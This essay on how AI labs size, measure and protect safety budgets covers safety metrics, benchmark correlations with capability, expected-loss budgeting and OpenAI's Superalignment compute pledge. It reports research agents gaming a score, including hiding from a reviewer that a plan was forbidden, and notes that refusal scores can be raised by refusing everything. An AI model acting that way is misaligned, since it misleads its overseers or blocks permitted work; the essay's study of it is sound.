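On the other hand, shares can give staff a reason to care about things that no bonus covers. In another version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, employees whose pay depends on output neglect the upkeep of assets they do not own, whereas independent contractors maintain the assets they do own. Staff who hold shares own part of the lab's reputation in this sense, and would lose money if a serious accident damaged it. But this works only to the extent that investors can see the risk and expect the company to pay for it. Shares therefore probably encourage security work more than research into dangers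 that are years away. A lab could pay its safety staff more in cash and less in shares, though they might resent it if the company did well.

### What a lab can count

The easiest parts of safety work to count are inputs, such as staff, money and compute, but these don't measure what the work achieved. A lab can also easily inflate them by relabelling other work as safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) observes that people often treat research as safety work by default when it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher, even if it is close to ordinary work on making models more capable.

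Milestones suit research whose benefits come late. A team might promise a working test for deception by June, and leadership can check whether it exists. But the team usually proposes its own milestones and can choose easy ones. It can also meet the deadline with a minimal version, and most of the people with the expertise to judge the test's quality are on the team itself.

Test coverage is the share of known dangers for which the lab has a test. A team can raise it by writing many shallow tests, and even thorough tests cover only the dangers someone has listed. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release auditing had not shown that misalignment this severe was present. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Those tests should help with the next model, but coverage could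 have been 100% before the incidents without revealing the problem.

Counting the vulnerabilities that testers find is more concrete, but a high count can mean good testers or a bad model. Testers paid by the count can also split one flaw into five or report trivial ones. Having two teams search separately helps estimate how many flaws remain. If one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 10 in common, the second team has caught half of the first team's flaws. If it catches half of all flaws, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so about 5 remain. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent. Two teams with the same tools will find the same flaws and miss the same ones, which makes the estimate of what remains too low.

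Incident counts are the measure closest to actual harm, but the worst incidents are too rare for their count to be informative, and a lab can lower its count of minor ones by monitoring less or narrowing the definition. A team that gets better at detection will report more incidents and look worse. Anyone who sees the count, including the board, also needs to know how closely the lab was monitoring.

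A lab can also ask safety staff for forecasts and check them later. Before a release, they might estimate the probability that outsiders will break a certain safeguard within 30 days. This tests their judgment, which is a large part of what the lab pays for. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. Someone who says 5% about events that happen 5% of the time gets 0.0475, while someone who says 50% about events that happen half the time gets 0.25. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first had easier questions, so people other than the forecasters should choose the questions. Forecasts about catastrophes are of little use because almost none of the predicted events will happen in time to check.

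### Safety scores that follow capability

Labs also score the models themselves on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Ren and colleagues tested in 2024 whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. They combined the results of chat models on a dozen ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one capability score. Then they ranked the models by that score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. In this selection of their results, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model:

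| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows fewer social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get around its refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

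Pairs of capability benchmarks correlated at about 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with general ability at least as strongly as ordinary capability tests do with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks have this problem, which can lead to what they called "safetywashing", where a developer presents a more capable model as a safer one.

Headquarters would have trouble scoring a safety team on these measures, because the team would get credit for ETHICS results and blame for sycophancy whenever the training staff produced a bigger model.

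A benchmark that tracks capability across models can still be useful for testing a method if researchers compare the same model before and after applying it. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that researchers have tended to drop such precautions once a benchmark becomes popular.

Later evidence from newer models is more mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models do when given tools to act with, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a widely used rating of general ability. This fits a pattern Ren and colleagues had tentatively noted, in which scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics correlate with capability, but scores on tests of how it tends to behave often do not.

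Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly, positively or negatively, with capability benchmarks than with each other. In one question from BBQ, a bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that developers report in recent commercial releases.

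Benchmarks with the same safety label often differed on which models were safer. Desai and colleagues caution that this does not necessarily mean the benchmarks are badly made, since a word such as "bias" covers several things. But the differences let a lab choose the benchmark that favors its models.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found similar disagreement among tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Out of 18 models, a small Llama model scored best at not completing harmful tasks but worst at recognising harmless records of agent behaviour as harmless.

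That second result comes from R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label such records safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower. Averaging accuracy on safe records with accuracy on unsafe records removes the program's advantage, since it then scores 0.5.

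If leadership scores a safety team on how often the model refuses harmful requests, the team can most easily improve its score by making the model refuse more of everything. Among the 134 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), those that did better on two refusal benchmarks tended to do worse on a test of unnecessary refusals, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Desai and colleagues found the same trade-off, so a refusal score means little without a score for unnecessary refusals.

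### Ten failures that researchers can score

Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), is probably the best evidence that some safety work can be scored meaningfully. In the study, AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods against ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and privacy violations. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing methods, testing them on a small open model with about 30 minutes of training per attempt, and trying again after seeing the scores.

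Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. For example, raising a model's benchmark score from 0.60 to 0.90 closes 75% of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and they combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third scored zero. They rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. This scoring addresses two of the weaknesses in ordinary benchmarks, because it always compares a model with the same model before training, and no single benchmark decides the result.

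According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When Chen and colleagues let agents work against only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over, which is a good reason not to base a team's funding on a single score.

The comparison with people is weaker evidence. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals closed 20% of the gap on deception on average, compared with 85% for the agents. But the researchers could not see a score and revise their ideas. Each agent result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal on deception at only 20%.

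Chen and colleagues found agents gaming the score in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent submitted the same method again in the hope of a luckier result. Others hid from the reviewer that their plan was forbidden, or built training data that imitated the benchmark.

In a further test, a weaker Claude model trained an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, this training closed 65% of the gap on audits of the same ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. The result is impressive if those ten failures are the ones that matter, but the study measured only those ten.

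Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they left out failures that are new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark. An agent has no score to improve in these cases. They also left out failures that may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which makes every attempt slow and expensive. They acknowledge, too, that they did not check whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

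Safety research is hardest to score when people can't easily judge its results, as with research on how to supervise models that are more capable than their supervisors. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) made a start on this problem by having Claude look for ways to use weak models to teach stronger ones. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated work on such questions could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. A good score would then add to the lab's confidence in a model it had failed to make safe.

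If a lab funds its safety staff by the gap they close, Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem will also arise among those staff. Researchers could improve results on a known failure or look for one that nobody has described, but only the first raises the score. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people then refine the best ones. This is close to the remedy of putting scored and unscored work in separate jobs. The agents, which cost about $4 an hour against the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human participants, would do most of the scored work. The lab's leadership would still have to decide how many people to fund for the unscored work, without a score to guide them.

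## Setting the size of the safety budget

A lab's leaders have to decide how much to spend on safety work before they have a good way to evaluate it. They can set aside a fixed share of the budget, estimate the losses that safety work would prevent, fund whatever it costs to meet a stated standard, or match what other hazardous industries spend. These methods can produce budgets that differ by a factor of twenty for the same company.

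### A fixed share

The best-known proposal for how much of an AI budget should go to safety comes from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. They asked major technology companies and public funders to put at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use, which they described as comparable to funding for capabilities. They argued that the stakes are very high and the field is small, with only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications on safety, but they did not derive the one-third figure from an estimate of harm.

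A fixed share works best when nobody can measure returns, for the same reason that guaranteeing each unit one block worked well in the four-block example. Outsiders can also check a fixed share more easily than a forecast of catastrophe.

The main weakness of giving a safety team a fixed share of compute is that the right amount may not grow at the same rate as the company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025. At that rate, a safety team with a fixed share would have to find good uses for four times as much compute within a year. If it could use only twice as much, a 6% share would fall to 3% even though its work had doubled.

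As with other input measures, a lab can raise its share by relabelling other work as safety. Bengio and colleagues' list is broad enough to make this easy, because it includes making models reliable in new situations and building defences for the rest of society.

Setting the safety budget as a share also doesn't determine who gives up the resources. The economist Li Gan models this choice for compute in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). If a lab takes compute from customers, they get less service now. If it takes compute from capability research, better models arrive later. The delay gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each new capability, but the lab also spends longer at each level of danger. In Gan's baseline, the compute should come from customers if they can quickly use most of the compute freed when the lab finishes developing its most capable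 models. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too. Gan calculates from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers. With those figures, the model's results support slowing capability research.

No major lab appears to have adopted the one-third target. In 2023, OpenAI had already promised one research programme 20% of the compute it then held. In 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed minimum compute shares for customers and for safety research, as Gan describes. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose incentives rather than a fixed share. They want the US government to prepare incentives for labs to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer, and to use them only if automated AI research crosses a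 danger threshold. The voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but sets no amount of compute for safety.

### Expected loss avoided

Computer security has a similar problem, since its successes are also attacks that never happen. *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, by Gordon and Loeb, is the standard economic treatment. In its model, a company would lose an amount *L* if someone broke into a system, and the chance of that without further protection is *v*, so the expected loss is *v* × *L*. Spending on security lowers the chance of a break-in, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The company should keep spending until the next dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar.

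Suppose a lab's expected loss from some danger is $500 million, and spending *z* million dollars on safety divides that loss by (0.02*z* + 1). The first $50 million then halves the loss, and $100 million cuts it to a third. The lab wants the lowest total of remaining loss and spending:

*total cost* = 500 / (0.02*z* + 1) + *z*

The total is lowest where (0.02*z* + 1)² = 0.02 × 500 = 10, which gives *z* ≈ 108. The first dollar spent avoids $10 of expected loss, and this return falls to $1 by the time spending reaches $108 million. The lab still expects to lose $158 million at that point, so the total is $266 million, compared with $500 million if it spent nothing.

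Here the best spending is about 22% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb showed that for two broad families of curves it never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%. The reason is easiest to see when every dollar removes the same fraction of whatever loss remains. If the first dollar avoids *x* dollars of loss, the best spending as a share of the expected loss is

ln(*x*) / *x*

This is zero when *x* is 1, because the first dollar only just pays for itself. It is small when *x* is very large, because a little money then removes nearly all the loss. It peaks at 1/*e*, or about 37%, when *x* is about 2.7. For the curve in the worked example, the peak is 25%.

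The 37% figure is a ceiling on spending as a share of expected loss. It is unrelated to Bengio and colleagues' one-third, which is a share of the research budget.

Mathematicians later extended the result to many other curves, as *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes, but it does not hold for every curve. Suppose a $450 million measure would remove the whole $500 million expected loss and anything cheaper would do nothing. The measure is still worth buying, even though it costs 90% of the expected loss. Some safety work may be like this, since a defence with one obvious gap may stop very few attackers.

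The model also implies that the most vulnerable system does not always deserve the most money, because it may cost too much to protect. A lab that followed this logic would spend more on reducing failures it already knows how to reduce, and less on problems where nobody knows how to make progress, such as supervising models far more capable than people, even if those problems are more serious.

### Harm the lab does not pay for

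The $500 million in the example was the loss to the lab itself. If the expected loss to the lab and everyone else is $5 billion, the condition becomes (0.02*z* + 1)² = 100, and the best *z* is $450 million.

A lab that counts only its own loss will spend only $108 million on safety, which leaves a total expected loss of about $1.58 billion. Another $342 million would bring that down to $500 million, but most of the benefit would go to outsiders. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an external cost. The usual remedy is to make the company pay for it, and Bengio and colleagues want governments to hold developers legally accountable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. If the lab expected to pay the whole $5 billion, it would choose to spend $450 million.

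Limited liability weakens this remedy because shareholders can lose only what they have invested. Suppose the $5 billion comes from a 1% chance of an accident that costs $500 billion, and the lab is worth $50 billion. The accident would bankrupt the lab and leave most of the victims' losses unpaid. The owners have a 1% chance of losing $50 billion, an expected loss of $500 million, so they would spend $108 million, the same as if the lab had no liability to outsiders, even though it is legally responsible for all the damage. Once an accident is large enough to bankrupt the company, its owners have no financial reason to care how much larger it might be.

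The largest labs have far more to lose than this invented one. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the company could seek a valuation of more than $2 trillion when it sells shares to the public. Its owners would therefore bear much of the cost of most accidents. But its draft prospectus for investors also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which no company could pay for.

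### Errors in the estimate

Nobody can estimate a lab's expected loss accurately, so it matters how much an error changes the answer. The table uses the same curve, with amounts in millions of dollars:

| Expected loss | Best spending |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0 |
| 500 | 108 |
| 5,000 | 450 |
| 50,000 | 1,531 |

Raising the estimated loss tenfold from $500 million multiplies the optimal budget by about four. For larger losses, the multiple approaches 3.2, the square root of ten. Errors in the estimate therefore matter less than they first appear to, although lowering it tenfold, to $50 million, cuts the budget from $108 million to zero.

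Spending too little costs more than spending too much in this example. If the true expected loss is $5 billion and the budget is $108 million, the total of spending and remaining loss is $739 million higher than necessary. If the true expected loss is $500 million and the budget is $450 million, the excess is only $234 million. A decision maker who thinks the two loss figures are equally likely should plan for their average, $2.75 billion, and spend about $321 million. In general, the average should include unlikely but very bad cases, which a single most likely estimate leaves out.

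The 0.02 is also a guess. If safety spending were half as effective, the lab with a $500 million expected loss should spend slightly more, about $124 million. If it were a tenth as effective, the lab should spend nothing.

### Losses that are final

The Gordon–Loeb model treats a 1% chance of losing $50 billion as equal to a certain loss of $500 million. An insurer with thousands of separate risks can reasonably do that. A lab worth $50 billion, however, could pay $500 million a year out of revenue but would not survive losing $50 billion.

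The company in the model also makes its decision only once. After an ordinary break-in, a real company can repair the damage, learn how the attacker got in and change next year's budget. Nobody could do this after a permanent loss of control over an AI system, so acting early, or waiting until people understand the danger better, has extra value. Gan's model captures part of this. In the baseline, the best plan allocates more of the safety compute early relative to customers' use, because knowledge gained early reduces every later hazard.

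The calculation also needs a price for the loss. Lawyers and insurers can roughly price stolen data or a week without service, but nobody has a defensible figure for human extinction. If the figure is high enough, even a tiny probability will justify almost any budget. The expected-loss method is therefore most useful for bounded harms. For the worst harms, it makes more sense to set an acceptable probability and then work out what staying below it costs.

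### Paying for a standard

Bengio and colleagues want developers to carry the burden of proof for their most powerful models. Before going ahead, a developer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risks are within set limits. Companies already write safety cases for aircraft, medical devices and defence software. *Affirmative safety* (2024) similarly argues that standards for advanced AI should draw on established practice in risk management and emergency preparedness.

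If a lab adopts such a standard, the safety budget is whatever it costs to meet it. This approach suits dangers that nobody can put a price on, and the cost rises with the model's capabilities. A lab can easily show that a weak model is safe, because the model cannot do much. Showing that a stronger model is safe will take more tests and better protections, and if the lab can't show it, the lab has to wait.

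Delays can be a large part of what safety costs a company. Anthropic's public filing of October 2026 revealed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The cost of that delay is unclear. Mowshowitz puts the company's revenue for July to September 2026 at $16.8 billion, an average of $5.6 billion a month. If delaying a release by a month cost 5% of that month's revenue, the company would lose $280 million, none of which would appear in the safety team's budget.

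Meeting a standard can also be very expensive. Suppose, in the $5 billion example, that the standard allows no more than $100 million of expected harm. The lab would have to spend $2.45 billion, and the last dollar would avoid only 4 cents of harm. Halving the limit to $50 million would roughly double the cost, to $4.95 billion. If a lab writes its own standard, its leaders will be tempted to relax it when they see the cost.

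It is also hard to show that a model meets the standard. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) thinks a mature understanding of AI risk could easily take decades, even with heavy investment in research. He suggests that companies publish rough commitments now, such as "if a model can do this, we will have these protections", and revise them as they learn. A lab can budget for these commitments, but the budget will change with every revision and may sometimes fall.

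To see how far the methods differ, take a lab with a research budget of $3 billion and the losses in the examples above:

| Method | Safety budget, $ million |
|---|---|
| Expected loss to the lab alone | 108 |
| 6% of the research budget | 180 |
| Expected loss including outsiders | 450 |
| One-third of the research budget | 1,000 |
| No more than $100 million of expected harm | 2,450 |

The order depends on invented numbers, but a lab that funds safety at 6% could truthfully say it spends more than its own financial interest requires, and an outsider could reply that it spends less than half of what it should.

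### Borrowing from other industries

Older industries are attractive models because they have already had accidents to learn from. Nuclear operators, for example, regularly perform extensive risk assessments. If a lab knew what share of costs nuclear operators or aircraft makers devote to safety, it could at least check its own share against theirs. If its share were much lower, its leaders would have to explain why it was enough.

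But safety spending in other industries is hard to define. A drug company's clinical trials test both whether a drug is safe and whether it works. The company's safety spending is probably well above one-third of its research budget if all trial costs count, and well below if none do. Much of the cost of making an aircraft or a reactor safe is part of its design cost, and accountants don't list it separately.

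Mature industries also spend mostly on protections that engineers already understand. A lab has to pay for those and for research into protections that don't exist yet, so spending the same percentage as an airline might not be enough. Karnofsky warns against confusing the early practices of AI companies with the risk management of mature industries. The comparison is probably more useful for copying methods, such as the safety case, than for setting a budget.

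### What labs are known to spend

No lab publishes audited figures for the money, staff or compute it devotes to safety. The most informative number is in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026. In one sample week, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, adds that safety's share of compute was 12% for research carried out by AI itself.

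| | Figure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: safety share of research compute, one week of July 2026 | about 6% | company disclosure |
| Anthropic: all compute and infrastructure, 2025 | $7.33 billion | press report on draft prospectus |
| Anthropic: all compute and infrastructure, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | company disclosure (prospectus) |
| Anthropic: compute spending not for paying customers, 2026 | at least 73% | outside estimate (Gan) |
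| Anthropic: all staff, September 2026 | about 5,300 | company disclosure (prospectus) |
| OpenAI: all cloud compute, 2025 | $16 billion | press reports cited by Epoch AI |
| OpenAI: all compute, 2026 | $50 billion | forecast in its president's testimony |

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta do not appear to have published a comparable safety share, and neither they nor Anthropic seem to publish a count of their safety staff. Even a small percentage can be a large sum, since 1% of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 is $500 million.

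Anthropic's 6% figure for safety work includes alignment, model testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Soni reports that when compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so a broader definition of safety work would give a higher share. Anthropic also points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models, so the safety share of its staff or salaries could be well above 6%.

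However, the figure covers only 13 to 20 July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, and Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels. A single week can be unrepresentative. For example, if a large training run had doubled total research compute that week, the same safety work would have been 12% of the total without that run. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators working inside the company verify such measurements.

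If the July week was typical, the share implies that safety compute cost Anthropic at most about $540 million in the first half of 2026, or 6% of its total spending on compute and infrastructure. If the 73% that did not serve paying customers all went to research, the figure is closer to $390 million. Neither figure includes salaries, and Anthropic does not confirm them.

Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no figure for safety research and described the returns on safety investment as unclear, according to The Indian Express. The public version, as Gan quotes it, says that Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". This suggests that even Anthropic's leaders may not routinely see what safety work costs.

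Comparing 6% with one-third exaggerates how far Anthropic falls short of the proposal by Bengio and colleagues. The proposal refers to the whole research budget and includes work that Anthropic's measure probably leaves out. But Anthropic would have to multiply its share by more than five to reach one-third of research compute on its own definition, and a different definition seems unlikely to account for all of that difference.

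### Diminishing returns and scarce researchers

The best argument against simply spending more on safety is that it may achieve little. Gan assumes, as a baseline, that half of what a lab learns about safety comes from work that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety. Raising that share from 5% to 10% would then speed up learning by only about a fifth. Raising it to one-third would take nearly seven times the original safety compute and speed up learning by about 80%.

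Those returns are assumed, and safety work can be worthwhile even if returns are slow. In the same baseline, which takes its risk estimates from the AI Futures Project, the lab shifts compute from serving customers to safety and uses more of its safety compute early. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Bengio and colleagues also point out that few people have worked on many of the open problems, which is a reason to expect good returns at first.

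Researchers may be harder to find than compute. If a lab doubles its safety payroll but has to raise pay by 30% to attract people, it gets about 54% more staff, some of them from safety teams at other labs. If every lab does the same while the number of experienced researchers grows by 10%, most of the new money will go to higher salaries. New researchers also need supervision, which takes time from current staff.

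AI agents may ease the shortage for some of this work. In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on using weak models to teach stronger ones, nine agents closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers working for a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, but the compute cost only about $18,000. At that price, a lab could run many more experiments without hiring anyone.

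This result is Anthropic's finding about its own model, on a task with a clear score. Cheap agents may even worsen the shortage of people for work without such a score, because people would have more results to check. A lab that wanted a much larger safety team would probably have to increase compute first and add staff over several years, starting with people who can train others. A sudden jump to one-third would be hard to spend well, but that objection is weaker if the lab promises the increase three years ahead.

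## Protecting the allocation once it is made

After a lab's leaders give processors to a safety team, they can nearly always find a more profitable use for those processors. The team faces the same problem as the managers in Brusco and Panunzi's model, whose headquarters cannot credibly promise not to take their cash. The best-documented case is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which did not receive the large allocation that the company announced for it in 2023.

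### Twenty percent of what

OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder, and Jan Leike, a researcher, led it. The company promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources who knew the team's work and who all said the team never got close to 20%. Its compute came out of the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and the sources said chief technology officer Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions.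 OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

In 2026, the New Yorker put the team's share at around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the shortage had been there from the beginning. The accounts are partly compatible, because an existing shortage can get worse. If the five are right, the team's compute depended heavily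 on Sutskever's standing with his colleagues. But a shortage from the beginning would mean that even he, a cofounder with a board seat, could not get the team what OpenAI had promised.

The wording of the promise made it hard to say what the team was owed. One source told Kahn that nobody explained whether the team would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the last year. The phrase "secured to date" also tied the promise to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the company ended that year with the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips, roughly a seventeenth of what it had two years later.

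Suppose the lab's fleet of processors in the first year is the same as the stock in the pledge, and then grows fourfold a year. The table shows what share of the whole fleet the team would get:

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the growing fleet | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the original stock each year | 20% | 5% | 1.25% | 0.3% |
| 5% of the original stock each year | 5% | 1.25% | 0.3% | 0.08% |
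| 1% of the original stock for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.25% | 0.06% | 0.27% |

The first row does not fit the words "to date", though a casual reader might have understood the pledge that way. Over the four years, that reading would give the team 85 times as much compute as either of the last two. Waiting also lets a lab keep the pledge with a smaller share of its compute. A lab that delivered nothing for three years could meet the last two readings in full with about 0.3% of its fourth-year fleet.

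This simplifies what "secured" means, since OpenAI may have counted chips it had ordered but not yet received. If its contracts covered four times as much compute as it was running, every figure in the last three rows would be four times as large, and the second row would require 80% of the running fleet in the first year.

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year, so the first column is the relevant comparison for the New Yorker's figure of 1–2%. That share is far below 20% and also below 5%, but it is consistent with the last reading. Under that reading, the narrowest, OpenAI could have given the team very little without breaking its promise.

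OpenAI later also broadened the promise. In a 2024 letter to US senators, it described the 20% as a commitment to safety work across the company over several years, and said it had never meant the compute for one team alone. The 2023 announcement partly supports this, because it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But it also presented the new team and the compute together, and described the goal as controlling superintelligent systems, which is much narrower than safety. On the broad reading, OpenAI could count tests of its current products towards the 20%.

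### Writing a rule that staff can use

A lab could avoid most of these disputes with a rule such as this one (the numbers are only an illustration):

- Alignment research, interpretability, dangerous-capability tests and research on monitoring get 6% of all the lab's compute each quarter, measured in H100-equivalents.
- At least half of it is on processors that no other job can interrupt.
- In a shortage, every unit loses the same percentage.
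- The safety function can carry up to a third of its allocation into the next quarter.
- Only the chief executive can cut it, in writing and with a quarter's notice.
- The board and the safety staff receive the reasons for any cut, and a quarterly account of what the function used.

The list of activities in the first item leaves out work that a product division would pay for anyway, such as most security for business customers. The lab should have someone other than the head of safety or the head of a product decide borderline cases. If it changes the definition of safety work, it should also recalculate the share for earlier quarters. Otherwise the share can rise without anyone doing more safety work.

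A safety allocation is harder to manipulate when it is a share of all compute than when it is a share of one category, because labs can move work between categories. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and counts 70 as research. A safety share of 6% of research compute is then 4.2 units. If the lab reclassifies 20 of the research units, which its engineers use to run coding agents, as a product expense, the same 6% is only 3 units. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic manages its compute as one shared resource and does not disclose how it splits it.

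The period has to be short when the fleet is growing this fast. At fourfold growth a year, an allocation equal to 6% of the fleet in January is only about 2% of it by October. Measuring the allocation in H100-equivalents also matters, because a lab could otherwise give safety staff the oldest 6% of its chips.

Priority is probably the most important term of the allocation in a busy lab. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar spent. The company says customers want more compute than it has. The next dollar spent on serving would probably bring in less than the average, but moving processors from a safety experiment to customers could still earn back several times its cost within weeks. If product staff may interrupt safety jobs whenever demand is high, the safety team might get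 its 6% mostly at night and on weekends. That is adequate for thousands of short tests but much less useful for a training experiment that needs the same processors for ten days.

Carry-over lets a team keep unused compute for later quarters when hiring is slow or projects run late. Without it, a team with compute left in the last week of a quarter will run something of little value rather than lose it. If carry-over is unlimited, however, the team could save up so much compute that the lab would have to stop other work to provide it.

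Requiring a quarter's notice prevents leadership from drawing on the safety allocation for every product launch. OpenAI's managers could turn down a flex request without giving notice or, as far as Kahn's sources describe, explaining the decision to the board. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, requires a designated Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources" to carry it out. This makes one person responsible for resources, but the policy contains no figure to compare them with.

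### Quotas, ring-fences, levies and outside money

The 6% rule combines a quota with a ring-fenced budget, but a lab could use either alone. A quota fixes the safety function's share and lets the amount change. A ring-fenced budget fixes an amount that the lab can move to other uses only through a stated procedure. A lab could also use a levy, which requires each product division to give up some compute for safety in proportion to what it uses.

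The hypothetical lab in this table has 100 units of compute in its first year. Products use 40 of them, and safety gets 6 under each method. In the second year, the lab either grows to 400 units, with products using 100, or shrinks to 50, with products still using 40.

| Method | First year | After growth | After shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota of 6% of all compute | 6 | 24 | 3 |
| Ring-fenced budget of 6 units | 6 | 6 | 6 |
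| Levy of 15% on product compute | 6 | 15 | 6 |

A quota protects safety funding best when the lab grows and worst when it shrinks. A ring-fenced budget works best when the lab shrinks, but growth makes it a smaller share of the lab's resources, which is why OpenAI's pledge was so small by the fourth year. A lab could promise whichever amount is larger and limit how fast it rises so that the safety team can absorb the increase.

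Product managers know the levy's price in advance and can plan for it. The levy also raises more when more people use the models, which is reasonable for work on misuse. But it doesn't cover the compute used to train new models. By Tom's Hardware's figures, serving customers accounted for at most 44% of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and at most 27% a year later. A 5% levy on serving would have raised about $51 million in the first period and $119 million in the second, or 2.3 times as much, while total compute spending grew to 3.8 times its earlier level. Extending the levy to training runs would correct this, but would also make it close to a quota.

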